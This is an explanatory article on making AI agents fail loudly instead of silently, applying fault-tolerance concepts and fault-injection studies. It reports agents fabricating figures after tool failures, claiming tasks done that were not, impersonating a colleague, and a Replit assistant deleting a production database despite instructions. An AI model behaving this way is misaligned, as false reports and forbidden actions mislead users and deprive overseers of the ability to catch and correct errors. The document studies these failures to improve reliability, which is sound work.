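# Designing AI agents to fail loudly rather than silently under distribution shift

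## What does it mean for an AI agent to fail silently?

An AI agent fails silently when it delivers a wrong result, or claims work it did not do, and no signal reaches anyone who could correct the problem in time. It fails loudly when the failure comes with such a signal. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers have worked on this distinction for decades, because a part that visibly stops is much easier to design around than one that keeps running and produces wrong values. The distinction now matters for language models, which companies let modify code, manage databases and run business processes with little supervision. The risk of silent failure is greatest when an agent meets conditions its developers did not train or test it for.

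A language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers add software called a harness, which builds the model's input, runs the tool calls that the model writes and delivers the final result. A tool is any function the harness can run at the model's request, such as a database query or a request to another company's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs). Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* adds that the harness decides when the loop of calls ends. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, and the word "agent" here covers both. Either one can signal a problem. The model may write that some data looks incomplete, or the harness may withhold the answer if two counts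 don't match.

In this invented example, a shop asks an agent every month for the total value of its orders. This month there are 480 orders averaging $50 each, so the right total is $24,000. The agent fetches the records from the shop's order service with a single request, as it did throughout testing. But an update has since limited the service to 100 records per request. The response still carries the usual HTTP success code, 200, and no notice that 380 records are missing. The 100 returned records also average $50, so they add up to $5,000.

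In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked 14 public research APIs for more records per page than the APIs allow. Six returned fewer records than requested, with a success code and no error.

### Fault, error and failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the user because the system overwrites the wrong value or never needs it.

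In the shop's case, the new limit of 100 records is a fault from the agent's side, and the resulting incomplete list in the model's input is an error. The failure occurs only when the agent delivers the $5,000 figure, and until then a person or an automated check can still catch the error. The agent also has an older fault of its own, because it reads only one page of results. This did no harm while the service returned everything on one page, so testing did not expose it.

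Avižienis and colleagues call an error "detected" once a message or signal indicates its presence, and "latent" until then. They also explain that when one component fails, its wrong output becomes an external fault for the component that receives it, which may then fail too. For example, the order service passes an incomplete list to the agent, which passes a wrong total to the shop's accounts.

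A tool can fail silently while the agent fails loudly, or the other way round. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, call a tool failure "signalled" when the response reports that the call did not succeed, for instance through a timeout or an HTTP error. It is "unsignalled" when the status looks like success but the content is empty, corrupted or cut short. The capped list is an unsignalled failure, but the user still learns of it if the agent notices that exactly 100 records is a suspicious number and reports the problem. An agent can also receive clear notice of a failure and keep it from the user. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of what agents report after a known failure, addresses this second case. A crashed test runner, for example, does not justify reporting that "the tests pass". Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet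 Failures* that agents respond to the error channel rather than to the content a tool returns, so the two cases are not equally hard for them.

Two common forms of silent failure in agents are false success and fabrication. In a false success, the agent reports the task as done but the state of the system shows that it is not. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says at the end of its run that it has booked a flight. If the database contains no reservation, the report is a false success. A fabrication is a specific wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, such as the shop agent's $5,000. The word does not imply an intention to deceive, and the shop's agent adds up its hundred records correctly.

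### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested an agent and those in which it now works. For a program that labels photographs, the main thing that can change is the photographs. More things can change for an agent, and Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort the possible changes into four groups.

Users may phrase requests colloquially, leave out details or bury them in background. A tool may change only its name, or it may keep its name and behave differently. In one test by Lv and colleagues, a tool that multiplied a value by 0.5 during training multiplied it by 0.1 afterwards, with the same interface and an updated description. Tools' responses may also change, from structured data to a plain-text log, or from a value to an empty string. The whole task domain may change too, so that requests, tools and responses are all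 new but the underlying problem has the same structure.

The model itself can also change. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists a model upgrade, along with a new prompt or a changed tool interface, as something that can make an agent worse without its developers noticing. An upgrade changes the agent rather than its surroundings, but the practical result is much the same, because the old test results describe an agent that is no longer in use.

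Changes like this are normal in working software. The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Many changes are easy to notice. For example, if a developer renames a tool and the agent calls it by the old name, the call usually produces an error. The changes that matter most here, like the shop's update, alter the meaning of a response but leave its form intact.

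An early shift does more damage to an agent than to a photograph labeller, which can get one picture wrong and start afresh on the next. Lv and colleagues write the agent's history at step *t* as

hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the user's request, each *a* is an action and each *o* is what the environment returned. The agent chooses its next action on the basis of this history, and the harness then appends the action and its result. A wrong observation at step 2 is therefore part of the basis for every choice from step 3 onwards.

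Suppose the shop also wants the agent to calculate a 3% sales commission. The agent computes $150, but the correct figure is $720. When asked to comment, it compares $5,000 with last month's sales and writes a paragraph about a collapse in demand. By step 10, the history contains several statements that agree because they are all based on the same short list, so the agent will not find a contradiction by rereading its work.

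### When a failure counts as loud

A loud failure meets four conditions: it produces a signal, the signal reaches a person or program able to act on it, it arrives while action can still help, and it identifies what went wrong. A failure that misses any of the first three is silent, even if the system recorded it. If only the last is missing, someone can still stop the system but will not know what to repair.

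The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, even though an internal system had signalled the fault before trading began. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy new trading code to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30, obsolete code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes. Between around 8:01 and the opening, the internal system had sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails referred to the order router and included the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the obsolete function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

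After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw an enormous position building up in one account. But that account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly work out where this one came from, and orders kept going out while the technology team searched.

In the same *Introduction*, Google's engineers allow a monitoring system three kinds of output: alerts, which require a person to act immediately; tickets, which require action within days; and logs, which they expect no one to read unless something else prompts it. By that standard, a log line does not make a failure loud. The shop's harness might write "100 records received, 480 expected" to a file, which would help someone investigating a month later, and still report the $5,000 figure. A caveat at the end of the agent's report is no better if the shop's dashboard displays only the number. Flagging everything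 doesn't help either, because an agent that attaches a warning to every answer soon fills an inbox like the one at Knight.

Whether a failure signal arrives in time depends on what people do with the result. If a shop cancels a stock order on Thursday because of an agent's wrong total, and a weekly comparison with the accounts exposes the error on Friday, the signal comes too late for that decision.

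### Loudly, rarely, safely

How loudly an agent fails is separate from how often it fails. Suppose one agent gets 2 totals in 100 wrong and gives no sign of it, while another fails on 10 in 100 and declares each failure. The first fails less often, but its user must check all 100 totals or accept the risk of an error, while the second agent's user only has to check ten. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate reliability from accuracy for this reason and divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That seems too strong as a general rule, since ten interruptions may be worse than two small mistakes, but it holds wherever a single undetected mistake would do serious harm.

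Ordinary scores don't distinguish silent failures from loud ones. For example, one robustness measure used by Rabanser and colleagues divides an agent's accuracy under injected faults by its accuracy without them. The shop's agent scores no better on this measure if it declines to give a total than if it reports the wrong total of $5,000. Declining to answer or act because the result can't be trusted is called abstention. To give credit for it, an evaluation must count wrong answers and missing answers separately.

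Safety is distinct from both reliability and loudness. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, and reliability as continuity of correct service. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. An immediate and complete report would have made that failure loud but not safe, because a report can only protect people from harm that hasn't happened yet. A silent failure can also be harmless, as when an agent puts a wrong total on a page that nobody opens.

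### Four endings for the order total

In the best case, the shop's agent suspects that the list is incomplete, makes four extra requests to get the four remaining pages, and reports $24,000. The update has then caused an error but not a failure.

Alternatively, the run crashes, perhaps because the harness checks the number of records and halts. The shop has no total, so somebody must investigate. The failure is loud as long as that person finds out about the crash.

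The agent may also report that it received exactly 100 records, cannot verify that the list is complete, and therefore gives no total. This abstention is an honest failure, meaning a run that neither succeeds nor claims to have succeeded. A person now has to spend a few minutes on the order service, but knows where to start.

Or the agent reports $5,000. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a nearly identical case, in which an agent that had received half the rows of a table reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

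The wrong total causes the least trouble of the four at delivery, because nobody has to do anything. The harm comes later and has no obvious limit. The figure is $19,000 too low, but it is plausible for a month's sales, and anyone who adds up the agent's records will get $5,000 again. The shop cuts its next stock order, a second agent feeds the figure into a forecast, and the manager explains the bad month to a lender. Each step carries the agent's error into someone else's work. When the mistake is discovered, the shop must correct the total and find everything that relied on it. This is why Kaynar and colleagues say an honest failure is recoverable downstream but a silent fabrication is not. A crash can do more harm when a deadline matters more than the exact figure, but the shop would at least know that it had a choice to make.

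Public health authorities in England had a silent failure that involved no AI. Fetzer and Graeber's *Does Contact Tracing Work?* describes how, between 25 September and 2 October 2020, a spreadsheet that had reached its row limit cut off the records of 15,841 people with COVID-19, about 15 to 20% of all cases. Contact tracers did not receive those cases in time, and nobody discovered the loss until 3 October. Because the gap happened to hit some areas much harder than others, Fetzer and Graeber could estimate its effect. The *Non-Technical Summary* of the published study reports that, over the following six weeks, properly traced cases were associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths than cases the tracers had initially missed.

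## Which kinds of failure does fault-tolerant computing distinguish, and which do agents show?

The shop's order total and the truncated spreadsheet in England both arrived in the expected format and without a warning, and only their content was wrong. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers classify failures in this much detail because the right defence depends on the type of failure. One spare is enough for a component that fails only by stopping, but if a component can return a wrong value, the system needs more spares and some way to compare their answers.

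### Four viewpoints on a failure

Avižienis and colleagues describe failures from four viewpoints: domain, detectability, consistency and consequences. The domain is what goes wrong. In a content failure the delivered information is wrong, and in a timing failure it arrives too early or too late. When content and timing both go wrong, the service either halts or becomes erratic, for example by sending a stream of meaningless messages.

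Detectability is whether the user gets a warning of a failure. Like the tool failures described earlier, a failure can be signalled or unsignalled. The detection mechanism can also fail, by missing a real failure or raising a false alarm.

When a system has two or more users, a failure is consistent if they all see the same wrong service. If they see different things, the failure is inconsistent, and some users may see correct service. Inconsistent failures are usually called Byzantine failures.

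The scale for consequences compares the harm a failure does with the benefit of correct service. A failure is minor if the two are of similar size, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater.

In these terms, the shop's $5,000 total is an unsignalled content failure. The manager, the accountant and the lender all see the same figure, which makes the failure consistent and leaves them no reason to question the total. The severity of the failure depends on what they do with the figure.

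Engineers can also design a system to fail only in certain ways. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-halt, or fail-stop, if it fails only by halting, to an acceptable extent. A fail-halt system that freezes on its last output is fail-passive, and one that sends nothing is fail-silent. A fail-safe system can fail in various ways, but nearly all its failures are minor.

The term "fail-silent" is easy to misread because it describes a desirable property. A fail-silent order service that could not produce a complete list would send nothing, whereas the shop's agent sends a wrong total without comment. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean the absence of any output, which is not the sense used here. According to lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, clients can tell when a fail-stop server has halted but not when a fail-silent one has, so a shop that receives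 no total still has to notice that one is missing.

### Halting so that others can tell

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building reliable systems from processors that halt automatically after any internal failure, before its effects become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, set out three conditions for a processor of this kind:

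- It halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives every failure and stays readable, so that another processor can continue the work.

Schneider wrote that real processors satisfy none of these conditions and that most are not even good approximations. He therefore built an approximation out of ordinary processors. To tolerate *k* failures, *k* + 1 processors run the same program, and 2*k* + 1 storage processes, each on a different processor, keep copies of its data. For a single failure, that means two copies of the program and three of the data. Whenever the program stores a result, both copies must send the same write request. If the requests differ or one is missing, the storage processes record the failure where other processors can read it and signal both copies to halt.

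Two copies of the program are enough because a comparison only has to reveal a disagreement. The data needs three copies because a reader needs a majority to get the right value when one copy is wrong. The guarantee no longer holds at *k* + 1 failures, because two copies that go wrong in the same way agree with each other.

Fail-stop belongs to a wider classification that designers of distributed systems have used since the early 1990s:

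- **Crash failure:** the server works correctly until it halts, then answers nothing until someone restarts it.
- **Omission failure:** the server does not respond to a request.
- **Timing failure:** the answer is right but comes outside the permitted interval.
- **Response failure:** the server returns a wrong value or makes a wrong change to its stored data.
- **Arbitrary failure:** the server may do anything, including all of the above.

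A component's failure semantics is the set of ways its design allows it to fail. The fewer kinds of failure it permits, the stronger it is. Designers can strengthen a component's failure semantics without changing the component itself. For example, a network cable may corrupt a message, but the receiving software can check an error-detecting code attached to each message and discard any message that does not match its code. A program that uses the connection may then miss some messages but will almost never receive a corrupted one. The check turns a response failure at one level into an omission failure at the next.

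### What weaker guarantees cost

Suppose the shop runs several copies of an ordinary program that adds up its orders, and wants the right total even if *f* of them fail. If the copies fail only by stopping, *f* + 1 are enough, so the shop needs two copies to survive one failure. Schneider (1990) explains in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach* that fail-stop processors produce only correct outputs, so the shop can use whichever answer it gets.

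If a copy can return a wrong value, two copies might report $24,000 and $5,000, and the shop could not tell which was right. To tolerate *f* faulty copies, it needs 2*f* + 1 copies in total, so that the correct ones outnumber the faulty ones and a majority vote gives the right total. This works even for arbitrary failures, as long as the part that counts the votes is reliable. Schneider also assumes that the copies are deterministic, start in the same state, process the same requests in the same order and fail independently.

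The number rises to 3*f* + 1 if the copies have to agree among themselves by exchanging messages. Suppose there are three copies, A, B and C, and one is faulty. B sends A a total of $24,000, but C reports to A that B sent $5,000. Either B sent different totals or C is misreporting what B sent, and A cannot determine which. A fourth copy, D, resolves this because A, C and D can compare what they received from B. If B sent them all the same total, at most one of them misreports it, and the majority is right. If B sent different totals, B is the faulty copy, so the other three report accurately what they received, end up with the same list of reports and make the same choice.

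Signing messages reduces the number of nodes needed, because one node can no longer misquote another. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) reports that GUARDS, a computer architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, uses four nodes to tolerate arbitrary failures, three if the nodes authenticate their messages, and two if they fail only by crashing.

The number 2*f* + 1 can come from different assumptions about failure. Paxos and Raft, two protocols that servers use to agree on a shared record, need that many servers even though they handle only crashes. A slow server can look like a crashed one, so every decision needs a majority to prevent two groups from deciding separately. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes running several agents on each step and taking a vote, uses the same number by treating a model's wrong answers as crash faults.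 But a wrong answer is a response failure, since a crashed server gives no answer. A vote among 2*f* + 1 agents can still work if at most *f* of them are wrong, but that is doubtful for copies of one model that all read the same incomplete list.

Designs that assume less about how components fail also use up spares faster. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (De Florio and Blondia, 2008) compares two ways to use four copies. A design that allows for Byzantine failures survives one failure of any kind, but after that it is no more dependable than a single copy, even if the failure was only a crash. A design that assumes copies fail only by crashing survives three crashes, but a single Byzantine failure defeats it.

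### How often the assumption holds

The better of these two designs depends on how often a failing copy really does just crash. Powell calls the probability that an assumption holds in the real system its assumption coverage, an idea he introduced in 1992. If *X* is the assumption, then

P(system works) = P(system works, given *X*) × P(*X*) + ε,

where P(*X*) is the coverage and ε is the chance that the system works although the assumption is false. A proof that a design is correct under assumption *X* concerns only the first factor. If the coverage is 99%, then apart from ε the system cannot be more than 99% dependable, however good the proof.

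Powell plots the effect for units that fail on average once in five years, which gives each unit about a 1 in 4,400 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A four-unit design for arbitrary failures breaks down when at least two units fail, about once in 3.2 million missions. A two-unit design for crashes breaks down about once in 19 million missions if 99.9999% of unit failures are crashes. If only 99% are crashes, it breaks down about once in 220,000 missions, because a single wrong value from either unit is enough to cause a breakdown. The two designs are equally good when about 99.94% of unit failures are crashes. Powell concludes that a more permissive assumption about failures is more likely to hold but does not always make the system more dependable, because it requires more units and each of them can fail.

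The same reasoning applies to an agent's warnings. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of 1,000 daily runs and signals 90% of its failures. The assumption that it signals every failure then has a coverage of 90%. Each day, 90 failures are loud, and the other 10 are wrong results that look right. Users receive 910 results without a warning, and one in 91 of these is wrong. With a coverage of 99.99%, they would receive one wrong result without a warning every 100 days.

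Retries do not remove the ten silent failures a day. If the harness repeats every run that signals a failure until a run ends without signaling one, the loud failures disappear, but the repeats add about one more silent failure a day. If an upgrade halves the failure rate to 5% but the agent now signals only 70% of its failures, silent failures rise to 15 a day.

### Where agent behaviour fits

The table below places six agent behaviours in these classes, as they appear to the user.

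| Behaviour | Class | Does it come with a signal? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout: no total by the deadline | Timing failure, or omission if no total ever comes | Yes, if the harness keeps time and reports it | A deadline |
| Endless loop: the agent repeats a request that cannot succeed | Omission, although the agent may go on acting | Often not, because the agent looks busy | A limit on steps or cost |
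| Skipped step: the agent never checks the record count | Omission within the run, and a response failure if the result is wrong | Usually not | A comparison of required steps with the log of tool calls |
| Fabricated value: a total of $5,000 | Response failure: wrong value | No | An invariant (a relation that must hold if the tool works correctly) or a second source |
| False success: a "booked" flight with no reservation | Response failure: missing change to stored data, plus a wrong report | No, the agent reports success | A query to the database |
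| Different accounts: the manager reads that the list is complete, the accountant that it is not | Inconsistent (Byzantine) failure | No, each account looks normal by itself | A comparison of the accounts |

Detecting failures with timeouts requires a known time limit. Powell points out that without guaranteed limits on communication and reaction times, one process cannot decide whether another has stopped or is just slow. Agents often have no such limit, because one task may take two minutes and the next an hour. Making the timeout long enough to avoid interrupting good work delays the detection of failures.

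An endless loop can be worse than a crash, because the agent goes on producing output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. This is a gray failure, meaning one that users experience but health checks miss, because a monitor that checked only for activity would not have detected the problem.

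The harness can also turn a crash, the easiest failure to handle, into a fabricated answer. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents directed by a coordinating agent. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator, and the harness then gave the user a final answer that no agent had produced.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how common each class is in the tools that agents call. Iannillo and colleagues collected discussions from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and used a language model to classify the problems people described. Of 14,829 failures, 10,393 (70%) were explicit errors, 1,939 (13%) were well-formed but wrong outputs, and 1,217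 (8%) were calls that never received a response. The researchers caution that these are shares of reported failures, not rates in operation. People report only what they notice, so wrong outputs probably make up a larger share of all failures.

### Are agents Byzantine?

The literature uses "Byzantine" in two senses. Schneider applies it to a component that may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously and in collusion with others, while Avižienis and colleagues apply it to one that gives different users different service. A model can write any text and request any tool call, but that may not be enough reason to treat every agent as Byzantine and adopt the defences that go with the term.

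Agents can fit both descriptions without any adversary. Nothing in the model limits the failures of the shop's agent to crashes or nearly correct totals. The agent also writes each message separately and partly at random, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) divides Byzantine agents into two groups. Faulty agents follow the agreed protocol but give wrong or noisy responses, for instance because the task is too hard. Adversarial agents ignore the protocol and may send contradictory information to different neighbours. The paper calls both Byzantine because the other agents cannot tell them apart. It describes faulty agents as only temporarily Byzantine, since another round of discussion may correct them. Most everyday agent failures, including the shop's, are of the faulty kind.

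The label "Byzantine" therefore accurately describes the worst case, but not how often each failure occurs. An agent that fabricates one answer in ten and an agent that does so once in a million runs are equally Byzantine. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) contrasts the well-defined failure modes of traditional models with the "semantic and probabilistic" failures of language models. Knowing the probabilities helps a designer choose a safeguard. A designer who knows that most wrong totals come from incomplete lists will check the number of records, rather than run four copies of the agent as they would if they knew only that it was Byzantine.

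Those four copies would not provide the classical guarantee anyway, because it assumes deterministic copies that fail independently. When two correct copies of a deterministic program receive the same requests, they give the same output, so any difference proves a fault. But two agents can both be right and still choose different words or a different plan. Their failures may not be independent either, since four copies that read the same 100 records may all vote for $5,000. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) calls it unclear how the classical guarantees carry over to agents with random, prompt-driven decisions. In its experiments, a single Byzantine agent could make consensus collapse.

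Schneider advised designers of life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures, but thought the fail-stop assumption was enough for most applications. The advice about Byzantine failures carries over to agents. The fail-stop assumption does not, because it requires components that usually stop when something goes wrong, and an agent may continue.

### Failure without a specification

The main objection to using these classes for agents is that they all presuppose a specification. In Schneider's definition, a component is faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification, but many agent tasks have none. If the shop asks for a paragraph on why sales changed, no document defines the correct paragraph, and two managers may disagree about whether the result is good enough. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) list the lack of an agreed failure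 definition as the first challenge. They consider a reliability claim valid only if it comes with such a definition, a description of the operating conditions and evidence.

Even in conventional software, failures can be "subjective and disputable", as Avižienis and colleagues wrote, because a service may follow its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users. The gap between meeting a specification and being acceptable is wider for agents. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that routes requests to several model providers, contrasts "infrastructure correctness", such as an HTTP code of 200, with "semantic correctness", which requires that the model received the right context and gave a coherent response. Infrastructure correctness does not reliably imply semantic correctness, so the catalogue classifies failures by whether they are silent.

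One answer to the objection is that parts of a task can have a specification even if the whole does not. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as

S = (G, I, A, B),

where *G* is the outcome that must hold at the end, *I* is the set of invariants, *A* is the set of authorised actions and *B* is the budget. For the shop, *G* could require a total that covers every order of the month, and *I* could require the number of records read to equal the number of orders in the service. *A* might allow the agent to read orders and write one report, and *B* might allow it 50 tool calls.

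Database writes are particularly easy to specify. If the agent also has to enter the total in the accounts, a program can check that exactly one new row exists, with the right month and amount. A program can also check parts of the paragraph on sales, since every figure in it should appear in the data. It still takes judgement to decide whether "a collapse in demand" is a fair reading of those figures.

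A partial specification makes some failures checkable, but someone must still judge the rest, because a result can meet every written condition and still be wrong. For example, a refund may appear in the database once, with the right amount, for a customer who was not entitled to it. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a failure caused by a fault in the specification, and they note that people may recognise such failures only from their consequences.

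The specification also determines whether an abstention counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues allow for "safe termination", in which the agent stops or hands the task to a person as the specification permits. Pan and colleagues count abstaining as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. But a missing total is still a failure, though a loud one, if the shop must close its accounts tonight.

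### Building the guarantee around the model

Processors and network links have strong failure semantics only if engineers build them in. A language model starts with none, because the way it produces text doesn't rule out any behaviour in the table. Training can make some failures rarer, but any guarantee has to come from the software around the model.

The harness can turn an agent's wrong value into a missing one, as the error-detecting code does for a cable. It can compare the number of records received with the number of orders and withhold the total when they differ. The amount of protection depends on the check. If the harness only tested whether the total was positive, the wrong total of $5,000 would pass.

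Schneider's conditions for a fail-stop processor also show why checking only the final answer is not enough. The processor halts before others can see a wrong change, but an agent acts throughout its run, so by the time it delivers an answer it may already have sent emails or, like the agent in the simulated company, renamed an account. The harness therefore has to check any action with an outside effect before carrying it out. Others must also be able to detect the halt, so the harness has to notify someone rather than just leave an empty cell on a dashboard. Whoever continues the work needs a record of completed actions that the harness keeps outside the model's history, since that history may contain the error that led to the halt.

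## How do agents behave today when their tools fail?

Researchers can't tell from bug reports how often agents fail silently, because people report only the failures they notice. They instead use fault injection, an old technique from dependable computing in which they break a component on purpose and observe how the rest of the system responds. For an agent, the component is usually a tool. The experimenter gives the agent a task with a known answer, makes one tool misbehave at a chosen point, and compares the agent's final answer with the correct one.

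In the shop's case, an experimenter who knows that the orders total $24,000 could put a small program between the agent and the order service that passes on only the first 100 records. The agent's answer then shows whether it recovered, failed honestly or fabricated. The experimenter also runs the task without the fault to check that the agent can do it. *AgentCheck* (2026), a testing tool for developers, makes this comparison stricter by changing only one tool response between the two runs, so developers can attribute a difference in the results to the fault.

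### Nine ways to break a tool

Kaynar and colleagues built a test of this kind with 30 tasks, which needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls each. The agents worked with real files and databases, a restricted command line and a small local web server. Every task had an answer that a program could check, and a second way to reach that answer that still worked after the fault.

Three of the nine fault types were temporary. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases each cleared on a retry half the time. The other six persisted no matter how often the agent retried: denied permissions, login requirements, missing files, scripts that exited with an error, malformed output, and partial results, in which the call succeeded but returned only some of the data.

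Four models each ran every task three times under each fault type that applied to it, for 2,100 faulted runs. Two were older open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The others were DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 graded each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

The three grades are coarse because two models agreed less often when they used more detailed categories. Kaynar and colleagues had the models sort 216 runs by behaviour, with categories such as "retry loop" and "drift", and they chose the same category for only 67% of the runs. When the models used the three outcomes instead, they agreed on 94%.

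| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Signalled share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 49% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 68% |

The last column divides honest failures by all failures. For the four agents together, this gives 37.1 / (17.3 + 37.1), or about 68%. This ratio estimates what Powell calls assumption coverage, for a user who assumes that the agent signals every failure.

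Haiku recovers far more often than either Llama agent but signals a smaller share of its failures, so an agent can improve at its work without reporting its failures more reliably. The Llama agents are still not a better choice. Among runs that ended in either a correct or a fabricated answer, 23% of Haiku's answers were fabricated, compared with 58% for the smaller Llama and 7.5% for DeepSeek.

The share of failures that the agents themselves reported could also be lower than 68%. Kaynar and colleagues count a run as an honest failure if the agent states no result or gives no answer at all, for example because it has used up its 20 steps. Such a run doesn't mislead anyone, but the agent hasn't reported a problem, and whether the user learns of the failure depends on the harness.

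### What the agent receives

Agents' behavior depended heavily on the type of fault. After partial results, agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs and failed honestly in 22.2%. After a denied permission, they fabricated in 15.3% and failed honestly in 78.1%. Agents therefore signalled about 37% of their failures after a partial result and about 84% after a denied permission.

The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because Kaynar and colleagues included runs where the partial-result fault fired but changed nothing, for instance because the response had only one row. This happened in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault fired. The 15.3% fabrication rate for denied permissions is close to the average for all faults, but agents almost never recovered from this fault and usually reported the failure. They had little chance to recover, since the experimenters blocked them from changing the file's permissions.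 With that block lifted, DeepSeek's success rate on the same tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, although the owner of a protected file might not want an agent to unlock it.

Kaynar and colleagues calculate that the type of fault explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of model does (about 6% versus 4%). Most of the variation comes from the particular task, chance, and combinations of fault and model.

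The researchers attribute the effect of partial data to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the damaged data as valid on first contact, neither repeats the call nor mentions a problem, and bases its answer on what it has. The retry counts appear to rule out the rival explanation that agents fabricate under pressure, after many failed attempts have filled their history with misleading material. Under persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once.

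But a partial result never visibly fails, so runs with a partial result and no other error fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. Kaynar and colleagues therefore also counted how often agents repeated the faulted call itself, but only for partial results and malformed output. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. Because these two faults persisted, a second call would also have returned damaged data, but an agent that made one would at least have doubted the first response.

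A further experiment gives better evidence because it varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the timing of the fault and its persistence the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs after partial data and in none after that message.

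For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only four percentage points, 37% against 33%. Silent ingestion cannot explain all fabrication, because an agent that invents figures after a plain refusal has not mistaken bad data for good. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) illustrates this other kind of fabrication with a benchmark of 200 tasks in which the agent lacks something it needs. In its main example, an agent cannot download a file, so it makes up the contents, saves them under the expected name and tells the user that the task is done.

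Other experiments also find that agents miss plausible wrong data more often than explicit errors. In Kraishan's trials with six models, agents treated the tool's response as a problem 91.3% of the time when it was an explicit error, and 58.8% of the time when it was a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. Even the lower figure overstates how often they detect wrong values, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials without an injected fault. Some of those reports were justified, since the test environments also produce errors themselves. In tests of five agent set-ups, *AgentCheck* likewise identifies silent data faults, rather than crashes, as the main weakness.

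### Reasoning and instructions

Most current agents write out some reasoning before each action. To test whether this helps, Kaynar and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with agents that had to act without writing any reasoning first. The share of correct runs barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% after partial results. The share of failures that the agents signalled fell from 68% to 53%. Written reasoning seems to have done little to help these agents finish the task, but to have given them a chance to note that a result looked incomplete.

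Kraishan's results appear to point the other way. He compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their plan 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. The two findings can both be true. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared models that differ in their training, and his ordinary models could also write down their thoughts. Kraishan also measured what an agent said right after the fault, while Kaynar and colleagues measured what it told the user at the end.

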